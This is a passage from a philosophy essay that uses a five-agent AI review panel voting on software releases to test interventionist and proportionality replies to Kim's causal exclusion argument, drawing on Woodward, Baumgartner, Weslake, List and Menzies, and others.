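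It is easier to question whether the verdict is distinct from its base. Sixteen vote profiles count as an approval, so approval in general is not identical to any one of them. Kim defines a higher-level property by its role and identifies each instance of it with whatever fills that role on that occasion. Tonight's approval would then be tonight's three-to-two vote, and would cause the release because the vote does. Baumgartner agrees that this blocks his argument. Kim's solution suits a verdict better than a standing attitude such as caution, because a verdict has an exact definition in terms of ballots. The drawback for holists is that the verdict has no causal power beyond that of the votes, though this need not matter to an engineer.

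The premise that the votes cause the release seems beyond doubt, but a similar argument reaches the opposite conclusion by starting from the verdict. Suppose the verdict causes the release. The release system responds only to the verdict, so any change in the votes that affects the release also changes the verdict. Because the verdict causes the release on a path that avoids the votes, no such change counts as an intervention on the votes under condition (iv), so the votes do not cause the release. Woodward's definitions therefore show only that the votes and the verdict cannot both be causes. Baumgartner's argument excludes the verdict because it starts from the premise that the votes are causes.

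The argument also applies to the agents' votes. Each vote supervenes on the text that an agent wrote, and the text supervenes on the states of memory chips, which also cause the release, so by the same reasoning the votes cause nothing. Kim denied that his own argument extends from minds to every whole with parts, but Baumgartner's applies to anything that supervenes on a cause of the effect in question without being identical to that cause. An individualist therefore cannot use it to deny that the panel is a cause while accepting that the agents are. If there is no lowest level, the argument would imply that nothing causes anything, which is a good reason to doubt the definitions.

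Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, two philosophers who defend higher-level causes, say that the test holds the wrong things fixed. To find out whether X causes Y, we should hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not the supervenience base of X. For the panel, holding the base fixed means asking what would have happened if the agents had cast the same ballots under the same rule but the panel had reached the opposite verdict. That is impossible, and Shapiro and Sober think an impossible situation is irrelevant to what the verdict causes. Baumgartner agrees that it is impossible, but replies that under Woodward's definitions this is why the verdict causes nothing. Shapiro and Sober have in effect replaced the theory with a weaker one without saying so.

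Reading (M) more leniently does not help. On that reading, X causes Y whenever Y would change if someone intervened on X. This conditional is trivially true when no intervention is possible, so the verdict would count as a cause of the release, but so would many other things. Baumgartner points out that Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module would count as a cause of itself, since it was the same event as the first human step on the Moon and nobody can intervene on an event with respect to itself.

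Woodward suggested in 2008 that causal claims are "ill-defined" when the interventions they describe are impossible. This also blocks the argument, since "the verdict caused the release" is then neither true nor false. Baumgartner objects that people who believe in higher-level causes think such claims are true and that experiments can support them. Woodward later revised the definitions so that an intervention may change the target's own supervenience base.

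### Whether votes and verdicts belong in one model

A different objection is that the votes and the verdict don't belong in the same causal model. Woodward and Weslake both require that each variable in a model can be set to any of its values, whatever values the others have, which Woodward calls independent fixability. The verdict and the five votes fail this requirement because nobody can set every vote to "approve" and the verdict to "reject". The verdict can share a model with one or two of the votes, since the remaining votes could still produce either verdict, but not with three, because three approvals already decide it.

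Weslake defends the requirement on the grounds that a causal model should let us test, for any two of its variables, whether one directly causes the other. No such test exists for the votes and the verdict. He finds the same idea in Sober's work on probability. The probability of a release given five approving votes and a verdict of rejection is undefined, rather than zero, because calculating it means dividing by the probability of an impossible combination.

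Markus Eronen, another philosopher in this debate, reaches a similar view from the causal Markov condition, a basic assumption of most methods for inferring causes from data. It states that, given its direct causes, a variable is statistically independent of everything else in the model except its effects. The condition applies only to models that leave out no common cause. For example, ice cream and suntan lotion sell well on the same days, and we would wrongly infer from a model without the weather that one causes the other. Suppose a model of the votes, the verdict and the release leaves out no common cause. Neither the votes nor the verdict has a cause in this model, and neither causes the other, so the condition implies that they are independent, but the votes completely determine the verdict.

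Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, argue that the condition explains correlations by causes, but here the correlation has another source. They extend causal models so that an arrow can stand for supervenience as well as causation. This allows a probabilistic exclusion argument by Alexander Gebharter, which they note does not need causal closure. Once we know the votes, we learn nothing more about the release from the verdict, so the most economical model has no arrow from the verdict to the release. Stern and Eva object that Gebharter relies on contentious assumptions about which variables belong together. The panel case raises a simpler problem. Once we know the verdict, we learn nothing more about tonight's release from the votes either, so a model with an arrow from the verdict and none from the votes is just as economical.

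Eronen proposed in 2012 that if the votes and the verdict do not belong in the same model, the votes should be left out. A model that contains only the verdict and the release meets the requirement of independent fixability, and the release still changes whenever the verdict does. Baumgartner replies that this makes no difference, because (IV), unlike (M), is not relative to a set of variables. The agents still vote, and anything that changes the verdict still changes their votes, even if the model omits the votes.

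One could make (IV) relative, so that an intervention has to be independent only of the causes in the model. Baumgartner shows that this lets in false causes even where nothing supervenes on anything. Suppose an engineer uses a switch to turn a dashboard light red whenever a test result is alarming. The agents read the same results and vote to reject. The light has no effect on the release, but consider a model that contains only the switch, the light and the release:

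- The switch controls the light.
- The model contains no other cause of the release from which the switch would have to be independent.
- Updates ship less often when the switch turns the light red.

The relative definition therefore counts the switch as an intervention and the light as a cause of the release, which repeats the barometer mistake. A theory of causation has to distinguish causes from correlations produced by a common cause, and it can't do that if a common cause stops mattering once it is left out of the model.

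Weslake has a better repair. He counts something as an intervention on X with respect to Y only if it passes the tests in every legitimate model that contains all three. The test results and the agents' votes can appear in a model with the switch, the light and the release, so they disqualify the switch. The full set of votes cannot appear in a model with the verdict, so it does not disqualify an intervention on the verdict. One or two votes can appear in such a model, but they make no difference to the release when the verdict is held fixed. The verdict therefore counts as a cause of the release and the light does not, and both results are correct.

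This repair does not help someone who believes in a group mind over and above the members. If such a mind could change while every vote and the rule stayed the same, it could appear in the same model as the votes and the rule. Changing it alone would then not change the release.

Weslake concedes that his version of interventionism still counts too many things as causes when a higher-level state depends partly on something that does not help produce the effect. What a pocket calculator's states mean, for example, depends on its physical workings and on how people interpret them. If the interpretation is fixed, changing the meaning requires changing the physical state, which changes the output. Weslake says the theory therefore counts the meaning as a cause of the output, though it isn't one. But air does cause a struck match to light, and that case has the same structure, because oxygen is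 the only gas in the air that matters. Interventionists still have to explain why the air is a cause and the meaning is not. A majority of ballots does not raise this problem, since the votes and the rule that make up the majority also produce the release. The panel's judgment *that the update is fit to ship* may raise it, because what a ballot means may depend partly on how the company reads it.

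### Whether supervenience is the faulty notion

Eronen came to think that the problem lies in supervenience, which both sides use to state their positions. Interventionism sorts correlations by their causes, but supervenience is a necessary correlation, and calling it supervenience does not explain it. Adding such a relation to the theory creates difficulties for both sides, and Eronen would rather give up supervenience than the interventionist defence of higher-level causes.

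The panel gives this suggestion some support, because we can replace "supervenes" with a description of how the panel works. If the verdict is a record that the software writes after counting the ballots, the votes cause the verdict and affect the release through it, so the argument fails at its third step. If the verdict is just the fact that at least three ballots are marked "approve", it is hard to see it as competing with the ballots as a cause, and Kim's identification of the two looks natural. The argument is strongest when we know that a group attitude depends on the members but do not know how. For example, the panel's caution about defects depends on the prompt, the memory, the rule and five language models, but nobody can write down the function that connects them.

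## Woodward's revised definition and what its tests cannot show

Woodward keeps supervenience and revises the definitions of intervention and causation. He thinks exclusion arguments are mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed. If a variable cannot change unless its supervenience base does, the experimenter may let the base change too. The revised definitions, (IV*) and (M*), explicitly allow this.

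### The revised definitions

(IV*) keeps the first two conditions of (IV), that I causes X and that it acts as a switch for all the other causes of X. It relaxes the other two:

- (iii*) Every causal path from I to Y goes through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
- (iv*) I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except those on a path through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.

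Woodward indicates how (M) should change without writing out a new version, so Baumgartner reconstructs it as (M*). Under (M*), X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible (IV*) intervention on X would change Y (or its probability distribution) while all other variables in V stay fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. The definition of a contributing cause changes in the same way, but also exempts any variable on a path to Y that starts from one of these related variables.

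Suppose an engineer installs a master switch that sets all five ballots to "reject", and uses it on randomly chosen updates. One is an update the panel was about to approve by four votes to one. The switch changes the verdict, and while it is on, the agents' opinions of the code have no effect on the verdict. The switch affects the release through the ballots. (IV) forbids this because the ballots are not the verdict, but (IV*) allows it because the verdict supervenes on them. Since the engineer chooses the updates at random, the switch is also independent of other influences on the release, such as server failures. It therefore counts as an intervention on the verdict. The update does not ship, so by (M*) the verdict is a cause of the release, as are the votes.

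The permission covers only the base, here the votes. If the switch also posted a warning that the on-call engineer might act on, it would fail condition (iii*), because that path to the release bypasses both the verdict and the votes. A rewritten system prompt still fails condition (ii), but this is less serious. Weslake notes that Woodward also accepts "soft" interventions, which influence a variable without cutting off its other causes. A new prompt can count as a soft intervention on the verdict, provided it doesn't also affect the release by a path that bypasses the verdict and the votes.

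A more cautious revision, proposed by Eronen, would combine (IV*) with the original (M) and leave the votes out of the model. The verdict would still count as a cause. Woodward also replaces (M) with (M*) because he thinks it is always a mistake to hold the base fixed. Another advantage of (M*) is that it applies to models containing both the votes and the verdict.

### Why the base may change

Woodward's first reason is an analogy with defined quantities. Nobody testing whether total cholesterol affects heart disease would try to change the total while holding both HDL and LDL fixed. Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* gives a further step in this argument but rejects the conclusion. If we hold the total and HDL fixed, LDL cannot change either, so a strict rule about holding other quantities fixed would imply that LDL does not cause heart disease.

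The same thing happens on the panel. Let T be the number of approving votes. If we fix T at three and also fix four of the ballots, the fifth ballot can't change. Under the strict rule, no vote would count as a cause once we added T to a model of the votes and the release. Weslake argues more generally that, since we can define a quantity like T for any variable, nothing could cause anything under the strict rule.

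Woodward's second reason is that scientists do not follow the strict rule. In a drug trial, researchers test whether a drug makes patients recover. They cannot vary the drug's large-scale properties while keeping its chemistry the same, but they do not conclude from this that the drug has no effect.

Weslake argues that this practice is sound. Experimenters control for a possible confounder so that it cannot produce the effect in place of the suspected cause. A variable should therefore count as a possible confounder only if someone could change it separately from the suspected cause, and nobody can do this with a full supervenience base. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) also denies that the lower-level realizer is a confounder.

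Baetu replies that an experiment is confounded whenever it cannot separate rival explanations, and that arguing about what can legitimately be controlled for does not make its result more conclusive. He would require comparability instead of holding things fixed. The experimenter runs two systems side by side that start out alike, face the same outside influences and differ only in the manipulation. The experimenter does not need to identify the background causes or keep them constant, because they should affect both systems equally.

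This is good advice for anyone who experiments on AI collectives. An engineer can copy the whole panel, including its memory, and give the new prompt to only one copy. But if the new prompt changes the outcome, the copies will differ in both their votes and their verdicts, so the comparison cannot show which level was responsible.

Baetu accepts that comparability does not solve this second problem. He traces it to uncertainty about what higher-level variables refer to, which only more information about the world can reduce. His example is a 1997 study by Rainville and colleagues, who used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant people found a painful stimulus without changing how intense it felt. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex also changed. The researchers reported the correlation but did not claim that the unpleasantness caused the brain activity. Baetu thinks they were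 right to be cautious, because nobody knows exactly what ratings of unpleasantness measure. The same kind of uncertainty arises for the panel's caution, though hardly for its verdict.

### Defined and irreducible attitudes

Baumgartner accepts what Woodward says about cholesterol and drugs, but denies that it helps anyone who thinks higher-level causes are irreducible. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, HDL and LDL. Saying that the total affects heart disease describes the same mechanism as saying that HDL and LDL do, only in less detail. The parts are not a second cause, so they cannot confound a test of the total.

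He says the same of the drug trial. Researchers assume that the drug works through its chemistry, so there is at most one process leading to recovery, and they therefore don't hold the chemistry fixed. If they suspected that the drug's large-scale properties had an effect of their own, they would have a reason to worry.

Weslake uses an example that looks more favourable to irreducible causes. A pigeon pecks at all and only red things, and someone shows it a scarlet one. It would be a mistake to deny that the redness made it peck just because we can't change whether the thing is red while keeping it scarlet. Baumgartner answers with the philosopher Eric Funkhouser's account of colour. On this account, red is a region in a three-dimensional space (hue, brightness and saturation) and each exact shade of red is a point in that region, so red is nothing over and above its shades. Mental states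 and brain states need not share dimensions as red and its shades do.

People who believe in irreducible mental states or group attitudes think there are two causes, the state or attitude and its base. When two distinct causes change together, experimenters normally try to separate them. Baumgartner concludes that defenders of irreducible causes need a further principle, that if two variables cannot vary separately because one irreducibly supervenes on the other, their correlation cannot mislead an experimenter. He claims only that neither defined quantities nor drug trials support this principle, not that it is false. Weslake's argument about confounders gives the principle some support, but the argument may show only that no experiment can treat the base as a rival cause, which leaves open whether the base is one.

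For AI collectives, Woodward's permission is therefore least controversial when a tally defines the group attitude. "At least three of the five ballots are marked 'approve'" is as reducible as total cholesterol, so even Baumgartner has no reason to insist on holding the ballots fixed. But this reducibility also means that the verdict is not independent of the members. All its effects are due to the ballots and the rule, and an engineer who knows both can already predict the release. The panel's caution might be more independent, but nobody has defined it in terms of the agents, so the cholesterol analogy supports the permission much more weakly in that case.

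Defined quantities also satisfy (M*) easily. Baetu observes that we could define total cholesterol as any function of HDL and LDL and it would still have an effect on heart disease. Similarly, when the panel stands at three to two for approval, overriding one approving vote makes the number of approving votes even and stops the release, so by (M*) the fact that the number was odd is a cause of the release.

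This holds for any quantity X that depends on all five votes. Take two vote profiles that give X different values. If only one leads to a release, an engineer who moves the panel from one to the other changes both X and the release. If both have the same outcome, take a third profile with the opposite outcome. Its value of X must differ from that of at least one of the first two, and moving between those two profiles changes both X and the release. In either case X is a cause, so we learn very little about the verdict by learning that it is a cause in this sense. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, similarly stresses how weak the basic interventionist condition is, and reports that Woodward has since set a stricter one for higher-level causes that make a distinctive contribution.

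Rellihan also argues that functional states, which many philosophers take mental states to be, face a special difficulty with Woodward's tests. On this view, to be in pain is to have some inner state that plays a certain role, which includes causing people to wince. The firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role in humans, and it is distinct enough from wincing to cause it. But being in pain also includes the fact that the firing plays this role, and that fact is not clearly distinct from effects such as wincing. Pain and wincing may therefore fail the requirement of independent fixability, and exempting the supervenience base cannot solve this problem.

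List's account of group attitudes is functional too. If the panel's state counts as a judgment partly because it guides the release, the judgment and the release are not fully distinct, and it is unclear whether one can cause the other. An engineer can avoid this problem by defining the verdict in terms of the ballots alone and then testing whether it influences the release.

### Structures that no test can tell apart

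(M*) and (IV*) limit what an intervention on a group attitude can be. Baumgartner shows that, under these definitions, every cause of a higher-level variable is a common cause of that variable and its base. The reasoning is the same as for the mimosa, where a touch affects the folding and the cells along separate paths.

Every intervention on the panel's verdict therefore also acts on the votes. The revised theory lets an engineer call the master switch an intervention on the verdict despite this effect.

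Baumgartner also finds that a higher-level cause can have very little influence of its own. Suppose an approval makes the release system send a signal to a server, which then installs the update. If the engineer holds the signal fixed, changing the votes and the verdict makes no difference to the installation. By (M*), the verdict is a direct cause of the signal and an indirect cause of everything that follows. It can therefore contribute something beyond the votes only at the first step outside its base, and after that its influence follows the same path as theirs. Philosophers who think that higher-level states have causal powers that their bases lack were hoping for more independent influence than this.

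Even at the first step, no experiment can show that the verdict contributes anything. Compare two causal structures. In both, the votes and the rule affect the release. In one, the verdict affects it as well, while in the other the verdict is idle, or in philosophers' terms epiphenomenal. The two structures predict these results:

| Manipulation | Verdict is a cause | Verdict is idle |
|---|---|---|
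| Override one approving vote at 3–2 | Held back | Held back |
| Override one approving vote at 5–0 | Ships | Ships |
| Replace majority rule with unanimity at 4–1 | Held back | Held back |
| Change the verdict at 3–2 but leave the votes and the rule alone | Held back | Ships |

Only the last manipulation would separate them, and it is impossible. Baumgartner shows that this problem is general. For every structure in which a higher-level variable affects something that its base also affects, there is another in which the higher-level variable has no such effect, and every possible (IV*) intervention has the same results in both. Yet (M*) always selects the first, and evidence cannot justify that choice. Whenever an intervention on the verdict changes something that the votes affect, the verdict counts as a cause of it under (M*), although the votes alone could account for the change.

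Baumgartner sees two ways to understand (M*). On a metaphysical reading, it implies that no higher-level variable is causally idle if interventions on it are accompanied by changes in the effects of its base. This is a bold claim about the world, and he knows of no argument for it. Someone who thinks that group attitudes are causally idle will reject (M*), so citing it against them begs the question.

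On a representational reading, (M*) is a convention for drawing causal graphs, under which we draw an arrow from the verdict to the release whenever interventions on the verdict coincide with changes in the release. We don't need to prove a convention true, but we also can't use it to find out what causes what. Baumgartner points out that we could equally well decide to draw as few arrows as possible, which he thinks would always favour the graph whose higher-level variable has no effects.

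For the panel, however, that convention would have the opposite result. With majority rule fixed, a graph in which the verdict is the only cause of the release needs one arrow and is consistent with every possible test, while a graph in which the verdict has no effect on the release needs five arrows, one from each vote. The preference for simple graphs is therefore not a general argument against group attitudes.

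Woodward replies that the two structures are one causal structure drawn in two ways. Interventionism is built on the idea that there is no causal difference without a difference in what happens under manipulation, and the two structures do not differ under any possible manipulation. It is therefore a mistake to ask which one is real, and the only remaining issue is which drawing is better.

An engineer can be satisfied with this reply, because both graphs have the same implications for every change that anyone could make to the panel. The reply is less useful to philosophers who hoped that experiments would refute epiphenomenalism by showing that higher-level states have effects. On Woodward's view, the experiments leave them with a choice between two ways of drawing the graph. The same applies to a holist who wants to cite the master switch as evidence that the panel's judgment does something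 that five votes and a rule do not.

In the conference abstract *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism*, Fazzini draws the milder conclusion that fat-handedness is a sign of where interventionism stops being informative. Fazzini compares mental causation with a layer of fluid heated from below, whose particles can organize themselves into rolls that then constrain how each particle moves. Interventionism implies that the higher level is a cause in both cases, but Fazzini thinks that measurements support this only for the fluid, because we have no evidence of how mental states interact with their bases.

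This contrast needs some care because the rolls cannot change without the particles changing either, and Baumgartner's pair of structures exists for the rolls too. Any extra confidence we have about the fluid comes from understanding how moving particles make up a roll, but we understand what makes up the panel's verdict at least as well. Nobody can yet derive an attitude such as caution from the agents, so Fazzini's conclusion is more plausible there: anyone who infers that the attitude is a cause relies on background assumptions that the experiment has not tested.

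### Loosening supervenience

All of these results depend on the assumption that a higher-level variable can never change unless its base does. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, propose giving up that assumption. They accept Baumgartner's later argument that Woodward's revision leaves us unable to tell whether the effect comes from the mental state, the physical state or both, so they do not rely on the revision.

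Let M be a mental variable and P its physical base. Ordinary supervenience implies that each value of P fixes the value of M, so that for every p there is an m with Pr(m | p) = 1. Probabilistic supervenience requires only that each value of M is realized by at least one value of P, and that for any two values m and m′ there is some p with Pr(p | m) ≠ Pr(p | m′). The physical state still limits which mental states are possible or likely, but it may allow more than one.

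Gebharter and Sekatskaya illustrate this with two mental states, m₁ and m₂, and four equally likely physical states:

| Physical state | Probability of m₁ in this state | Probability of this state given m₁ | Probability of this state given m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| p₂ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Both mental states are possible in each of p₁, p₂ and p₃. An intervention could therefore change M from m₁ to m₂ while P stays at, say, p₂, and an experimenter could see whether anything else changes. Strict supervenience ruled out this test, and the exclusion argument fails once the test is possible.

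The drawback is that M could then affect a physical outcome even while a sufficient physical cause of that outcome stayed the same, which contradicts causal closure. Gebharter and Sekatskaya respond that one can either give up closure or keep it and say that mental states affect only other mental states. They defend the general idea by analogy with causation, which philosophers long took to be strictly deterministic but many now regard as probabilistic. They also report that Craver considered the same relation in 2017 and found it conceptually possible but neither well motivated nor helpful.

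Their definition of supervenience is very weak. Many causes and effects also satisfy its second condition, so the difference between supervenience and an ordinary correlation depends entirely on what it means for one state to realize another.

Probabilistic supervenience would help only if a group attitude could still vary after everything that helps determine it, including the result of any random draw, was fixed. That is hard to imagine in an AI system whose complete state an engineer can, in principle, save and run again. An aggregation rule that uses chance does not provide an example. Suppose the panel's software picks one of the five ballots at random and adopts it as the verdict. With three approving votes, the panel approves with probability 0.6, and an engineer can change the verdict by repeating the draw, without changing a vote or the rule. But the draw helps determine the verdict,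 so it belongs in the base. Once we include it, the base fixes the verdict with probability 1, and repeating the draw changes the base. The random choices that language models make when they generate text can be handled the same way, by including them in the description of each agent.

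## The reply from realization-insensitivity

Even if the votes and the rule fully determine the verdict, the release need not depend on exactly who voted which way. List and Menzies base a reply to the exclusion argument on this point in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. They conclude that a higher-level state can cause an effect that its realization does not cause.

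### Two conditionals

List and Menzies start from the idea that causes make a difference to their effects. On their account, F causes G if and only if two conditionals are true:

- (i) If F were present, G would be present.
- (ii) If F were absent, G would be absent.

A conditional is true if its main clause holds in all the closest situations where its "if" clause is true. The closest situations are those most like the actual one in the respects that matter.

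The first conditional rules out causes that are too general, and the second rules out those that are too specific. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, only the two highest doses cure an illness, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails (i), because 100 mg would not have cured the patient. "Exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because the patient might have taken 200 mg and still recovered. "At least 150 mg" passes both, so it is the cause. The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that causes should be "proportional" to their effects in this way, and List and Menzies see their conditionals as a more general version of his requirement.

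Now suppose that agents A, B and C approve an update, D and E reject it, and it ships. If the closest alternatives are those in which one agent votes differently, there are five of them:

| Agent that votes differently | Agents that approve | Verdict | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | Reject | Held back |
| B | A, C | Reject | Held back |
| C | A, B | Reject | Held back |
| D | A, B, C, D | Approve | Ships |
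| E | A, B, C, E | Approve | Ships |

The exact vote profile passes (i), since these votes lead to a release. It fails (ii), because the update still ships in two of the five alternatives. The verdict passes both, because the update ships in the closest situations where the panel approves, and the release system holds it back in all three where the panel rejects. The verdict, rather than the exact profile, therefore causes the release.

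The other 15 approving profiles give the same result. When four or five agents approve, changing one vote does not stop the release, so the exact profile fails (ii) even more clearly.

### How a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one

List and Menzies call a causal relation realization-insensitive if the effect still occurs in some of the closest situations where the cause has a different realization, and realization-sensitive if it occurs in none of them. They prove that a higher-level cause excludes its realization as a cause exactly when the relation is realization-insensitive. The panel meets this condition, because the update also ships if D or E joins the majority.

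They call this "downwards exclusion". The reverse, "upwards exclusion", is also possible. If a pigeon pecks only at scarlet things, the target's scarlet colour, rather than its redness, causes the peck, since the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. When a higher-level causal relation is realization-sensitive, both levels are causes, and the exclusion principle is false. Kim regarded the principle as virtually true by definition, but on this account its truth depends on the system.

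List and Menzies cite a study by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded from single neurons in monkeys' brains. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many patterns of individual firings produce the same average rate. List and Menzies conclude that a monkey's intention causes its movement and that the exact firing pattern does not. The recordings alone do not establish this, because the argument also assumes that the monkey would have had the same intention if the firing pattern had been slightly different.

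List and Spiekermann use the same idea to defend holistic explanations of political regularities that are robust to changes in how individuals realize them. Their examples come from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations. By this standard, "updates ship when the panel approves them" is a regularity about the panel, because it holds for all 16 approving profiles.

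This kind of robustness affects how people judge causes. List and Menzies borrow a case from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagines writing a reference that gets one applicant a job. As a result, a rival moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Those descendants would never have lived without the letter, but it sounds wrong to say that the letter caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have broken the causal chain. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, observes that people tend to regard such highly sensitive causal claims as defective or non-standard, which is weaker than saying that the claims are false.

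Kim could reply that he means causes that produce their effects, not causes that merely make a difference to them. List and Menzies answer that nobody has made the idea of production clear. If production only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant. Production is clearer in a computer, because an engineer can trace how the release system reads and counts the ballots. But the trace also shows that the system uses only the count, as List and Menzies would expect.

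Their conclusion is also less radical than it sounds, because the excluded votes are still enough to bring about the release. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, following Weslake, notes that downwards exclusion is therefore compatible with causal closure if closure requires only that each effect have a sufficient physical condition. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, similarly point out that the higher level is "independent" here only in the sense that it has some effects that its realizations do not cause. Most physicalists think higher-level causes work through lower-level mechanisms, and the panel's verdict works through the ballots.

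### Facts about members that pass the same test

An individualist can accept all of this and describe the members differently. The exact profile fails the second conditional because it includes the votes of D and E, which made no difference. The individualist can instead cite only the fact that A, B and C all approved. In the closest situations where this fact does not hold, one of the three rejects and the release system holds the update back. This fact therefore passes both conditionals. It is a fact about members, it guarantees the verdict, and the verdict does not exclude it.

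This works only for narrow majorities. If A, B, C and D all approve, the update would still have shipped had any one of them not approved, so the fact that these four approved fails (ii). List and Menzies set aside cases of overdetermination, and a four-to-one vote resembles one because any three of the four approvals are enough. Their account therefore can't be used to argue that individual agents bear no responsibility for a large majority's decision.

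The description "at least three agents approve" works for every majority. It refers to the number of ballots, not to a group attitude, but it tracks the release exactly as well as the verdict does. In their proofs, List and Menzies represent a property by the set of possible situations in which it holds. While majority rule is fixed, "the panel approves" and "at least three agents approve" hold in the same situations, so the two conditionals give no reason to prefer one over the other.

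The two descriptions no longer match if the rule could easily have been different. Suppose the company almost adopted a unanimity rule, so that situations with that rule count as close. Three approvals would not have been enough to ship the update under that rule, so "at least three agents approve" now fails (i), while the verdict still satisfies it. But the individualist can include the rule and say that enough agents approved to satisfy whatever rule was in force, which again matches the verdict exactly.

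The reply therefore defeats individualists who insist that only the exact state of every member can be a cause, but not those who allow general facts about members, because the panel's verdict is itself such a fact. The reply may be more useful for an attitude like caution. A list of all the combinations of prompts, memories and model states that make a panel cautious would be unmanageably long, and "the panel is cautious" may be the only usable way to say what these combinations have in common. The group-level description would then be hard to replace, but this would not show that caution is anything over and above the agents and what they share.

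### When the realization matters

Whether the votes behind a verdict matter depends on what the release system does with them. Suppose the company reprograms the system to send unanimously approved updates to every customer at once and all other approved updates to a small test group. The panel approves an update by five votes to none, and every customer receives it. In the closest alternatives where the panel still approves, the vote is four to one, and only the test group receives the update.

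The relation between the verdict and the full release is now realization-sensitive, and the exact profile satisfies both conditionals. The verdict's relation to a coarser effect, that at least one customer receives the update, is still realization-insensitive. List and Menzies remark in a note that the level of the cause may depend on how the effect is described, and that coarse effects usually have coarse causes. An engineer therefore has to check for each effect whether the details of a vote matter.

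Their definition of realization-insensitivity is also weaker than the name suggests. Suppose a bug makes the release system ignore any approval that E supports. When A, B and C approve, the update ships. It would also have shipped if D had joined them, but not if E had. Since one of the two nearest alternative approvals still leads to a release, the relation counts as realization-insensitive. Anyone who wants to rely on the verdict without looking at the votes needs the stronger guarantee that every approving profile the panel might produce leads to a release.

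### Which alternatives are closest

The results so far depend on treating the alternatives in which one vote differs as the closest. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) tests the account with a pigeon that pecks at all and only red things. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and take one out at random. They show the pigeon the disk they drew, which is crimson, and it pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. The disk's being crimson therefore passes both conditionals, even though the exact shade is still irrelevant.

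The panel has the same problem. Suppose D and E run a model that rejects every update of this kind, while A, B and C could each easily have voted differently. The closest alternatives are now the three in which only one of A, B and C rejects, and the update ships in none of them. The exact profile becomes a cause of the release, although the release system treats the votes as it did before.

Jäger's other objection concerns the first conditional. In Lewis's standard theory, no situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself, so (i) is automatically true whenever F and G both occur. List and Menzies need (i) to rule out causes that are too general, so they let other situations tie with the actual one. Jäger objects that they don't explain how many situations tie, and that the results are very sensitive to this. For the three-to-two vote, they change as follows:

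| Situations that tie with the actual one | A's approval | Verdict | Exact profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the same votes and a working server | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Also those in which one vote differs | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Also those in which the server fails | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

In the second row, A's approval fails (i) because B might have rejected the update while A approved it. In the third, the verdict also fails (i) because the server might have failed after the panel approved.

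Jäger also doubts that ordinary language allows such ties. Anna bets Beth that the light will come on if Anna flicks the switch. If Anna flicks it and the light comes on, she has won, and Beth cannot refuse to pay because the wiring was loose and the light might easily have stayed off. List and Menzies answer in general terms that context and the standards of each discipline determine which variations count. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to choose the relevant alternatives before the account gives a result.

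Jäger proposes replacing both conditionals. A cause must be "required", meaning roughly that the effect would not have occurred if something less specific had happened without it. It must also be "enough", meaning that nothing more specific is required. The exact profile is not required, because the update would have shipped if the panel had approved with different votes, however unlikely those votes were. This solves the problem with the stubborn agents. The proposal also rules out the fact that A, B and C approved as a cause, but not the fact that at least three agents did. The drawback is that a cause must include everything the effect requires, so the full cause of the release is the verdict together with a working server and much else. On this theory, two levels can never both cause the same effect, so the exclusion principle still holds, though it sometimes favours the higher level.

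### Woodward's disagreement

List and Menzies present their account as a form of interventionism, but Woodward does not accept it. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends a different interventionist reply. In the published chapter, he attributes the disagreement partly to the role of proportionality and partly to different assumptions about counterfactuals.

According to Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, while List and Menzies require Y to be absent in all the closest situations where X is absent. If an engineer overrides A's approval in the three-to-two vote, the exact profile changes and the update does not ship. For Woodward, this one intervention is enough to make the profile a cause. The verdict is also a cause, and neither excludes the other.

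Marras and Yli-Vakkuri add that on Woodward's account a higher-level cause always has a realization that is also a cause. An intervention that removes the higher-level cause must also remove its realization, and the effect disappears with both. The group can therefore never replace its members as the cause. They infer that the mistake in Kim's argument is the exclusion principle.

Philosophers have also objected to making proportionality a condition for the truth of causal claims. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, discusses an example from Shapiro and Sober in which a function gives Y the value 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X was in fact 3, it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 just because X = 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward distinguishes claims that report a nonexistent dependence, which are false, from claims that omit an existing one. "The votes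 of A, B and C in favour and D and E against caused the release" is true, but it omits the 15 other profiles that would have had the same effect. On this view, proportionality is a matter of degree and a reason to prefer some true causal claims to others.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri likewise think that the two conditionals work better as a requirement on good explanations. "The cause of lung cancer causes lung cancer" may be true, but it explains nothing. Some critics regard proportionality as only a convention about how people talk. Woodward finds very little systematic research on whether proportionality guides people's causal judgments, apart from experiments by Lien and Cheng (2000), which found that it strongly influences them. Even a strong influence would not show whether disproportionate claims are false or merely unhelpful.

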